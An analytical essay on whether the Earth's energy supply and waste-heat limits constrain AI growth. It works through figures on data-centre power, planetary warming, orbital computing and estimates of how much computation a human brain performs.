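A computer in deep space could radiate its heat directly into the cold sky, but the radiator would have to be enormous because radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature. By Gurses's figures, a radiator at 3 kelvin needs about 300 million times the area of one at 300 kelvin to radiate the same power.

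Cold computers on Earth could save energy if they used better devices. Superconducting circuits have almost no resistance, and adiabatic versions have used about 10^-20 joules per gate at 4.2 kelvin. A large helium plant needs around 230 watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^-18 joules per gate, some 280 times less than a CMOS gate. A small cooler can need 10,000 watts per watt removed, which cuts the advantage to a factor of 6.5. These figures exclude the memory and the connections to room-temperature equipment that a full computer would also need.

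### Bits learned per joule

Knowing the minimum energy of an operation does not by itself tell us the minimum energy intelligence needs. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) try to connect the two by counting bits of useful information per joule. They measure how much a system learns about its environment and how much control its actions give it over what it later observes. For a system that reuses its memory, the Landauer limit caps learning at 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

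A worked example compares two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts text better, saving 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

That is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit, but the difference doesn't measure the room for improvement, because the result grows with the length of the test. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would have given 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such figures are comparable only when they use the same benchmark and the same energy accounting, including whether the total covers cooling and training.

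Incomplete accounting can make a system look better than physics allows. A reversible machine can copy information into blank memory with almost no heat if it works slowly enough. Its bits per joule then have no upper limit, but only because the calculation leaves out the energy used to blank the memory. Including that energy restores the Landauer limit, and reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule shows how slowly the machine had to run.

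## How much computing the Earth can power and cool

Premise 2, that a planet can supply only so much power and shed only so much heat, is certainly true. The argument against the Singularity depends on how large those limits are and how soon computing could reach them.

### The power available

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Sharma cites. The IEA expects about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Gurses gives an average of 55 billion watts for 2025. Total human energy use, including fuel for vehicles, furnaces and power stations, is about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, roughly 350 times the 2025 average for data centres. The Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it, so it absorbs 1.2 × 10^17 watts, more than 6,000 times what people use.

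Older estimates of computing's share were much rougher. aleph.se's *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimated that the world's computers used 2.5 × 10^12 watts. That cannot have been right, since it is about 70% of all the electricity the world now generates.

The table shows how many FLOP per second each level of power could support at two efficiencies: Sharma's 10^12 FLOP per joule for current AI hardware, and Forethought's rough maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule at the Landauer limit.

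| Power source | Watts | FLOP/s with current hardware | FLOP/s at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^30 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^32 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^34 |
| Kardashev Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 3 × 10^35 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.6 × 10^36 |

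The bottom right-hand figure approximates the sunlight-based limit in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*. Type I comes from a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by how much power they use. Sharma describes Type I as the energy striking a planet, although the Earth intercepts 17 times as much.

The first row assumes that data centres run only AI. Sharma estimates that AI used 5% to 30% of their computing in 2024, which gives 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s after overheads. Today's energy supply could in principle support thousands of times more AI computing than that, which by a common estimate would match about two billion human brains. Sharma concludes that physical capacity "is not what binds", and that how much energy people choose to use for computing matters far more.

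His comparison is slightly too generous because it treats all energy as electricity. Gurses estimates that the world uses 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity it delivers, so 2 × 10^13 watts of mixed fuel and power would run fewer than half the machines in the table. People also need most of that energy for other things. The conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin, because even 1% of the total, turned into electricity at that rate, would be about 1.6 times what data centres used in 2025 for all purposes, including AI.

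In Sharma's projections for single training runs, the largest run in 2026 uses an estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 83 million kilowatt-hours. If the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will reach 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP in 2035. On today's hardware, that would take about 6,700 terawatt-hours, or a quarter of the electricity the world used in 2024. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI chips, the same run would take 325 terawatt-hours. That is about 1% of the world's electricity, and nearly four-fifths of what all data centres used in 2024. Growth in training runs will therefore probably slow within a decade or so, while their power use is still far too small to affect the planet.

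### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Over its surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, the planet absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. In balance it radiates the same amount, and radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. The temperature that matches 238 watts per square metre is 255 kelvin. (The ground averages about 288, because the atmosphere traps heat.)

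Now add heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, which is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. To radiate 1% more, the planet must warm by a factor of

1.01^(1/4) = 1.0025,

which is about 0.6 degrees. This leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. If heat from machines has the same effect per watt, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 degrees of warming, with a range of 1.5 to 2.4. That is three times the figure without feedbacks, and roughly what the carbon dioxide people have added so far will cause by itself.

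On the same scale, the heat from all current human energy use warms the planet by about 0.03 degrees, and data centres account for less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. For now, the carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them matters far more than their heat.

The heat that computing adds to the Earth also depends on its power source. Fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat, while wind power only redirects energy that the Earth already receives. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call both wind and solar power thermodynamically safe for this reason, but a solar panel adds heat if it is darker than the surface it covers. If desert sand reflects 40% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the Earth absorbs an extra 30 watts for every 100 watts of sunlight that hit the panel. A panel that converts 20% of the sunlight therefore adds 30 watts of heat to supply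 20 watts of electricity. Over dark ocean, the same panel would add almost no heat.

By contrast, a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases three joules of heat for every joule a computer uses, so data centres running on such plants would reach the 1% level with a third of the computing.

If the ground receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, solar panels that are 20% efficient supply 40 watts per square metre. Powering today's data centres would take about 1,400 square kilometres of panels, a little less than the area of Greater London. Supplying 1.2 × 10^15 watts would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa.

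### How soon growth would get there

The 1% level is a reasonable stand-in for a heat ceiling, since few people would knowingly accept another 1.8 degrees of warming. It is about 22,000 times the power that data centres used in 2025. If that power grows by a fraction g each year, reaching the level takes

t = ln(22,000) / ln(1 + g).

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the growth of data centres at 12.7% a year since 2015 and 15% over the last five years.

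| Growth per year | Years from 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 338 | 2363 |
| 10% | 105 | 2130 |
| 12.7% | 84 | 2109 |
| 15% | 72 | 2097 |
| 20% | 55 | 2080 |
| 30% | 38 | 2063 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. At 15% annual growth, a ceiling ten times higher would delay it by only 16 years. This is the most persuasive feature of the argument, because covering more desert with solar panels would barely change the date. The argument's greatest weakness is its assumption that one growth rate will hold for decades.

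Computers' power use grows more slowly than their speed because they also become more efficient. In a blog post, *Bit operations*, the astronomer Greg Laughlin finds that supercomputers became about 1,000 times as efficient over twenty years, while the combined speed of the top ten rose nearly 10,000-fold. Their power use therefore grew about tenfold, or 12% a year, close to the growth rate of data centres' power use. He expects the efficiency trend to reach the Landauer limit in about fifty years.

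If efficiency stopped improving and demand did not slow, power use would have to grow as fast as computing. Suppose computing grows 61% a year and efficiency 40%, so power use grows 15%. The last section put the efficiency limit of ordinary silicon at about 200 times the level of current chips, which would be reached in 16 years at that pace. If efficiency then stalled and computing kept growing at 61%, power use would reach the 1% level in about 2057 instead of 2097. But demand would probably slow, because each extra unit of computing would become much more expensive once chips stopped improving.

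### Laughlin and Adams's computational crisis

Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues wrote the best-known version of this calculation as a working paper in 2021. According to Centauri Dreams's summary, they estimated that artificial computing used two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or about 2 × 10^10 watts. Assuming continued exponential growth, they find that computing will need all the sunlight the Earth receives, roughly 10^17 watts, in about a century. Reaching that level in 100 years requires growth of about 17% a year, slightly above the recent rate for data centres. Starting from the 2025 figure, growth of 15% a year would take 103 years, so their estimate has held up well.

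In a later post, *reversible*, Laughlin shortens the time to "within decades". This is harder to support, because reaching 10^17 watts in 40 years would require growth of 43% a year from the 2025 level, about three times the recent rate.

The working paper's deadline for superhuman AI, mentioned in the first section, is the start of this crisis. AI must also have transformed civilisation by then, because the energy shortage will restrict its development afterwards. This is the most direct link between premises 2 and 4 in the literature. Most of the other arguments set a ceiling rather than a deadline.

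The deadline still leaves room for much more computing. By Laughlin and Adams's own figures, power for computing could rise 5-million-fold before the crisis, and efficiency could improve by a factor of more than 10^7. Together, these gains would let machines do about 5 × 10^13 times as much computing as they did in 2021. If that is not enough for superhuman AI, a shortage of computing is probably not the main obstacle.

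Development could also continue after the deadline. The planet's total computing would stop growing, but researchers could spend another century improving the software on existing machines with a constant supply of power. The inference also assumes that AI improves only while total computing grows.

In the passage that Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) quotes, Laughlin and Adams offer three ways to avoid the crisis: practical reversible computing, an economy that can grow without ever more computation, or an economy that stops growing exponentially. The first would lower the energy each operation needs, and the other two would remove the growth that the forecast assumes.

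Most of their paper concerns a far more distant possibility, a computer made of dust in the wind of a dying star. They calculate that its best size would be 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light takes about 30 hours to cross. The wind would carry the computer away, so it would have to be rebuilt every 300 years.

### Two papers from 2026

Nachtrieb of MIT and Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin calculate how long human energy use can grow before its heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin Limit. At 15% growth, this takes 67 years.

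The time is short mostly because Nachtrieb and Smith start from all human energy use and grow it at 15% a year. That is the growth rate of data centres, which used about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. If only data centres grew at that rate, the oceans would boil after 107 years. (The paper's formula compounds continuously, so 15% is slightly faster than in the table above.) They justify applying the rate to all energy use by assuming that AI will become the main driver of demand, and project that its electricity use will match everything else's by about 2050. That date holds only if all other electricity use stops growing. If it grows at 2% a year, the rate they use elsewhere for other demand, the date moves to about 2056. Their starting figure for AI, 1.5% of the world's electricity, also covers all data centres, most of which do little AI.

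The formula also contains a smaller error in the opposite direction. It compares a boiling surface with the planet's radiating temperature of 255 kelvin instead of its actual surface temperature of about 288 kelvin. Using the surface temperature gives 62 years. Boiling is a very lenient limit in any case. If all human energy use grew at 15% a year, its heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after 27 years.

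Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds 1.6 × 10^31 joules, enough for 25 billion years at the current rate of energy use. Even if use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would last about 147 years, so heat becomes the limit long before fuel does. Their simulation leaves out the heat limit and shows fusion power growing until the deuterium runs out in 2200, about a century after the oceans would boil according to the first calculation.

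They assume that more efficient chips may provide "temporary offsets" but won't change the growth rate of power use, which they chose as an input. This assumption is defensible for calculating heat, because a joule warms the planet equally whichever chip uses it, but it is a poor one for forecasting, because the growth rate depends on how fast efficiency improves and how buyers respond.

Zhu and Zhu also leave out any trend in chip efficiency, but for a different reason. They think that AI will at first save more energy than it uses by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. For example, they estimate that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel, which holds about 10,000 times as much energy. They expect these savings to run out eventually, as machines come to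 run most production, while the computing keeps growing.

They describe four paths from there. Without AI, energy use climbs until it exceeds the Earth's limit. With AI, society can use the energy it saves for more computing and end up about where it started, keep the savings and stay below that level, or expand until it is just short of the limit. They prefer managing the growth to halting it, and propose an "exchange rate" between the heat that AI adds and the heat it saves.

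None of this is quantified, not even the limit itself, and using AI to cut waste would barely delay a planetary heat limit. However good AI becomes at cutting waste, it cannot save more than the 1.9 × 10^13 watts people use now. That is less than 2% of the 1.2 × 10^15 watts that would warm the planet by 1.8 degrees. If data-centre power were growing at 15% a year, eliminating every other human use of energy would postpone reaching that level by about six weeks. Such savings still matter a great deal for carbon emissions over the next few decades.

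Zhu and Zhu also suggest that the limit may be much closer than a simple heat balance implies, because ecosystems can absorb stress for a long time and then change abruptly. This is possible, but heat from human energy use currently equals only 0.016% of absorbed sunlight, and they offer no evidence of a threshold near that level. A warmer planet radiates more heat, so they are mistaken that the Earth's "heat outlet" is already near its maximum capacity. The Earth can shed the extra heat by warming, and the harm comes from that warming.

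### Why growth might slow first

One objection to all these dates is that no quantity in the economy has grown at 15% a year for a century. World energy use grew 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. Even at that rate, it would reach the 1% level in about 190 years, without any extra growth from AI.

They list several factors that could slow AI's growth. Rising electricity prices would make AI less profitable, and developers may run out of human-written text to train on by about 2032. They also expect the industry to shift from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task. Of these factors, only rising prices would clearly limit growth at planetary scale. A shortage of text need not reduce the use of existing models, and a billion small tasks can easily use more power than one large training run.

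Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Laughlin's *reversible* post estimates that Meta's computing hardware, then equivalent to 600,000 H100 chips, cost $8 billion a year, compared with about $0.5 billion for power. The hardware figure assumes that each chip costs $40,000 and lasts three years. Laughlin estimates that power will cost more than the hardware in about eight years if each new generation of chips keeps drawing 40% more power.

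This growth cannot continue to the heat limit. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.2 × 10^15 watts would cost about 10^15 dollars a year, roughly nine times the world's current output. If data-centre power grows 15% a year and the economy 3%, the electricity bill alone passes a tenth of world output in about 2075, more than twenty years before the heat reaches the 1% level. Data-centre growth would have to slow towards the economy's growth rate well before then, unless power became far cheaper.

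People who expect a Singularity can reasonably reply that the economy would not keep growing at 3%. If machines did most of the work, including building power stations and more machines, output might grow as fast as computing, and the bill might remain affordable. In that case the physical limit, rather than the cost, would stop growth. So planetary heat is a serious constraint mainly if an intelligence explosion is already well under way, which makes it a poor reason to think that one cannot begin.

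### Shortages of grid power and chips

Many current complaints that AI is running out of energy are about powering individual sites, a much smaller problem than the planet's limits. A large data centre needs a gigawatt or so at one site, with a grid connection, transformers and permission to build, and any of these can take years. Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, aims for 10 gigawatts by 2029. That is 1/2,000 of human energy use, but Sharma notes reports that the programme has turned partly to leasing instead of building its own sites.

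The IEA projection implies that average data-centre power demand will grow by about 10 gigawatts a year until 2030. If a region cannot supply its share, projects there will wait or move. Such shortages slow the growth of computing but do not cap it, and they ease as utilities add capacity.

Chip production is even further from planetary scale. Terafab, a joint venture that Elon Musk announced in March 2026 for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, aims to make enough chips each year to draw more than a terawatt (10^12 watts), about 18 times the power of all the world's data centres in 2025. Sharma writes that construction had not begun. If Terafab made one terawatt of chips a year and each chip lasted five years, their total power would level off at 5 terawatts, and their heat would warm the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree. Reaching the 1% level would take around 240 such factories.

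A shortage of chips or grid connections can delay a Singularity by years, but it is not evidence that the planet is too small to support one.

### Computing in space

Even a firm limit on heat applies only to heat released on the Earth. Several companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and waste heat radiates straight into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX applied in early 2026 for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and wrote in its application of becoming a civilisation that uses the full power of the Sun. Daily Friend's *Elon's next big hairy audacious gamble* (2026) adds that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, bought the rocket company Relativity Space to launch servers, and that Google's Sundar Pichai thinks the idea is "starting to make sense". These were plans and filings, and Smith works for one of the companies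 that would sell the launches.

Promoters often describe cooling in space as free. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is an excellent insulator, with no air or water to carry heat away, so an orbiting computer has to radiate all of it. A perfectly black, flat panel at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts per square metre from each side. Rejecting one gigawatt therefore takes

10^9 / (2 × 459) = 1.1 million square metres,

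or about 1.1 square kilometres, before allowing for any sunlight or earthlight that falls on the panel. At 350 kelvin, the area falls to 0.6. Zhu and Zhu's estimate of several square kilometres is reasonable for a site of a few gigawatts.

That is a very large structure compared with anything in orbit, but the solar panels would be larger. Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 25% of it need 2.9 square kilometres per gigawatt. Radiators make an orbital data centre larger and heavier, but not physically impossible.

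Zhu and Zhu also ask about the heat that launches release on Earth. A rocket that burns 1,000 tonnes of methane, at 50 million joules per kilogram, to lift 100 tonnes into orbit would use 5 × 10^8 joules per kilogram of cargo. If a kilogram of satellite supports 100 watts of computing, it keeps the same amount of heat off the planet in about two months. Manufacturing would add to the total, but a satellite that works for several years should offset it.

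The number of launches is a bigger difficulty. At 100 watts per kilogram, one gigawatt of capacity weighs 10,000 tonnes and needs 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Moving all of 2025's data-centre load would take 5,500 launches, and reaching 1.2 × 10^15 watts would take about 120 million, so computing on that scale would need factories in space or on the Moon. The computing would also have to be done away from the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that beams power back to planets, but power used on the Earth heats the Earth, wherever it was collected.

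If orbital industry developed, the room for growth would be enormous, but exponential growth would still use it up. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, total human energy use growing at 15% a year would match the Sun's output after 204 years. After 237 years, civilisation would have to spread faster than light to reach new stars in time to sustain that growth.

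## The human brain as a measure of what AI must cost

The Earth could power thousands of times more AI computing than it does today. Whether that is enough for AGI depends on how much computing a mind needs, and the only working example is the human brain, which runs on an estimated 10 to 20 watts. According to two published arguments based on the brain, a machine that matched it would need an impossible amount of power.

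### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimates that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), about half of all the power people use. He puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, which makes computers less efficient by a factor of 10^12. If their efficiency doubles every three years, they will need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to catch up. He doubts that engineers could manage so many doublings without changing how computers work.

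Krauss does not say how much computing he attributes to the brain. Sandberg calculates the figure in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a 2016 white paper for the Sapience Project, a think tank that studies intelligent computing. The average computer then used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Graphics chips used about 1 nanojoule per operation, so the same power would support 10^22. Both rates are higher than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg also points out that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well. If a brain performs 10^22 operations per second, such a chip had only about a hundred-billionth of a brain's computing power, but understanding speech is surely a larger fraction of what a brain does.

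The 120-year estimate is also longer than necessary, because it counts the time until a computer matches the brain's 10 watts. A machine that drew 100 megawatts, as a large data centre does, could still be useful. Reducing the power from 10 terawatts to 100 megawatts takes 17 doublings of efficiency, which is 50 years at Krauss's rate and 33 at the two-year doubling that Epoch AI found for AI chips. Specialised hardware would shorten this further. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, Sharma's figure for current AI hardware, even 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take only 400 megawatts.

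### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) estimate in five steps how much more energy a computer simulation of a brain uses than real brain tissue. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Their argument is easier to test because they show how they reached the estimate.

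1. A simulation of 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts and about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. It took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than life. Over eight hours, 270 kilowatts comes to 7.8 × 10^9 joules.
3. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse. Scaling up in proportion gives 2.7 megawatts for the mouse and 2.7 gigawatts for the human.
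4. A human brain uses 12 watts, so they put its advantage at 9 × 10^8.
5. To run at the brain's speed, the computer would need 30,000 times as much power, which raises the advantage to 2.7 × 10^13.

They use this ratio, f, in an equation for the power of an artificial superintelligence:

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the brain's 12 watts, and G is the number of people the machine must match. The factor s is how far it must surpass them, which they set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. To surpass all 8 billion people together, the machine would need

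12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

An AI would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts to surpass one person. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with the generating capacity of the United States, about 1.2 × 10^12 watts, and conclude that a superintelligence cannot emerge without radical advances in engineering. They don't claim that it is impossible in principle, and suggest that machines made of organic molecules rather than silicon might achieve it.

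Step 4 has an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed figure. With exactly eight hours of computing per simulated second, the paper's data give an f of 6.5 × 10^12. The power needed then falls to 1.9 × 10^24 watts for all of humanity and 2.3 × 10^14 watts for one person. Step 5 is correct and does not double count, because 2.7 gigawatts would run the simulated human brain at only a 30,000th of normal speed.

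Only the figure for all of humanity exceeds what a planet could supply. It is about 2% of the Sun's entire output, and no planet could survive the heat. The figure for one person is about 50 times what people use now, even before correcting the error, but only 0.8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Supplying that much power would be ruinously expensive and would warm the climate by more than a degree.

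### Which assumptions produce the result

The equation's f combines two figures that follow from the simulation's speed and power use. Simulating one second of human brain activity at this level of detail would take 28,800 seconds at 1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so simulating it in real time would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. The hardware performed 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 270 kilowatts, which is 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. The table replaces these two figures, one at a time, with Sharma's values of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and 10^12 FLOP per joule. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and s stays at 3.

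| Change | To surpass one person (watts) | To surpass 8 billion people (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| None (as printed) | 9.7 × 10^14 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Correct the division | 2.3 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Use current AI hardware | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Assume 10^16 FLOP/s per brain | 3 × 10^4 | 2.4 × 10^14 |

Surpassing one person now takes 30 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles. Better hardware lowers the estimate by a factor of about 185, while assuming a lower computing rate for the brain lowers it by a factor of 42 million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how much computing a brain is assumed to do.

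G matters even more for a machine that must surpass everyone, because it multiplies the power by 8 billion. Even with the lower computing rate, the machine would need about 12 times all the energy people use. Stiefel and Coggan reasonably argue that people achieve far more together than alone, but 8 billion brains spend much of their effort on seeing, moving and sleeping, and many of them work on the same problems. A machine equal to 10 million full-time researchers, at 10 kilowatts each, would draw 100 gigawatts, about twice the power of the world's data centres in 2025.

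The choice of s makes little numerical difference, but the justification for it weakens the paper's case. If three times a chimpanzee's computing is enough to separate humans from chimpanzees, then a modest increase in computing can produce an enormous increase in ability.

Stiefel and Coggan say that a machine that reproduces what a brain does without the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but that this would not solve the problem. With the division corrected, the saving reduces their estimate for one person to 2.3 × 10^11 watts, a fifth of American generating capacity. On current AI hardware, it would be 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the power of one large data centre. Both figures contradict their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to a figure orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial country's supply.

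### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed decades of estimates. The most common method counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send one another through connections called synapses. It estimates the whole brain's operations per second by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and the number of operations per spike. For example, 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, firing once a second, with one operation per spike, come to 10^15 operations per second.

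A second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second and arrived at 10^14 for the whole brain. Other methods start from the brain's energy use or from how much data its parts exchange.

The table lists some of the estimates in Carlsmith's review and the one implied by the Blue Brain figures. The last column shows the power each would require at 10^12 operations per joule, treating all operations as equal, although the definition of an operation varies between estimates.

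| What the estimate counts | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at 10^13 synapses, in 64-bit words | 10^12 | 1 watt |
| The retina's work, scaled up | 10^14 | 100 watts |
| Spikes at 10^15 synapses, once a second | 10^15 | 1 kilowatt |
| Spikes at 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 times a second | 10^17 | 100 kilowatts |
| 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse | 10^19 | 10 megawatts |
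| Interactions between proteins | 10^21 | 1 gigawatt |
| Blue Brain simulation, scaled up | 4 × 10^23 | 400 gigawatts |
| A real-time simulation of the brain's molecules | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^17 watts |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 watts |

The estimates span 31 orders of magnitude, mostly because they assume different levels of detail. They range from a computer that would fit in a single room, if only spikes matter to thought, to one that no planet could power, if individual molecules matter too.

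The smaller disagreement over firing rates is easier to resolve, because the brain's energy supply makes an average of 100 spikes per second very unlikely. According to research Sandberg cites, neurons averaging more than about three spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He also cites a simple budget in which 10^11 neurons fire once a second at 10^-10 joules per spike, and 10^15 synapses each receive a signal once a second at 10^-14 joules. The neurons and synapses each use 10 watts, for a total of 20.

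Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He warns that these are personal judgements in an unsettled field. Researchers at a workshop on brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, favoured a level of detail that needs between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. But an emulation has to reproduce how a brain works, which Carlsmith's estimates do not require.

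Neuroscientists do not yet know how much detail a brain simulation can safely leave out. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of conditions. This supports Stiefel and Coggan's suspicion that simple models of neurons miss something. It may also mean that researchers lack the right measurements, such as the strength of each connection, which a wiring map does not show and more computing would not supply.

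*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives a high estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on a theory that neurons store information in long repeating patterns of activity. Ma and Guo calculate that the brain is 79% efficient relative to the Landauer limit, and treat this as support for the theory. At that efficiency, a 20-watt brain at body temperature would have to erase about 850 bits per FLOP. The efficiency figure also conflicts with a study Carlsmith cites, which found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

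### Detailed and simple simulations

Newer simulations show how strongly the computing requirement depends on the model. In 2025, a team from the United States and Japan simulated a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of almost ten million neurons, including their branches. The model is about the size of the Blue Brain simulation, but it ran only 32 times slower than real time, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

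*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the Fugaku run's speed at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That works out to about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron per simulated second, some 160 times fewer than in the Blue Brain run. The two models include different biology, and Fugaku is a much larger machine, so the energy saving may be smaller. Still, replacing one detailed simulation with the other changes the supposed computing requirements of a mind by two orders of magnitude.

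Simpler neurons reduce the requirement much further. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated about 77,000 neurons, each reduced to a voltage that builds up until the neuron fires. The network has about 300 million synapses and represents a square millimetre of cortex. On four processors, it ran 22.7 times faster than real time and used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of activity.

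That is 12.6 joules per simulated second. If energy grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a network of 86 billion would need about 14 megawatts to run as fast as a living brain. The corrected Blue Brain figure is 7.8 × 10^13 watts, more than five million times as much. Communication between processors would probably raise the 14 megawatts, and Stiefel and Coggan insist that neurons this simple "will certainly not suffice". Even so, the energy needed depends greatly on the simulation's level of detail.

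The energy needed for the same simulation is also falling. In 2018, the most efficient system listed in *Constructive community race* (2025) used 0.47 microjoules for each spike delivered to a synapse in this network. Schöfmann and colleagues used 0.013 microjoules, or 36 times less, although their figure counts only the processors' power. A real synapse uses about 10^-14 joules, which is still roughly a million times less. This gap reflects the extra energy needed to imitate neurons on current chips, so it would matter to AI only if AI had to imitate neurons.

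Feng and colleagues have simulated a network as large as the human brain, with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a Chinese supercomputer. It sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, close to Sharma's estimate for a brain. The agreement means little, because a faster computer would run the same simulation at a higher rate. The simulation also used only about 1% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed. Most of the difficulty was in moving spikes between processors and looking up synapses in memory, which a count of FLOP does not measure. The network also lacked a person's knowledge and abilities, so its size alone is weak evidence of the resources intelligence requires.

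### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

The comparison fails because physics sets the work needed to move the cart, while the number of steps in a calculation depends on the method. Someone can add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with 999 additions, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of 1,000 items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 100-watt computer that finishes in 100 microseconds uses 0.01 joules, about seven million times less.

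Sandberg thinks AI could save energy on harder tasks for similar reasons. A simplified model of a neuron needs only 13 operations per millisecond, compared with about 1,200 for a standard model of its electrical currents, and specialised chips can save another factor of 10 to 100. The largest savings might come from working directly with higher-level ideas instead of simulating billions of neurons. He does not claim to know how large these savings would be, and says AI could turn out either more or less efficient than the brain.

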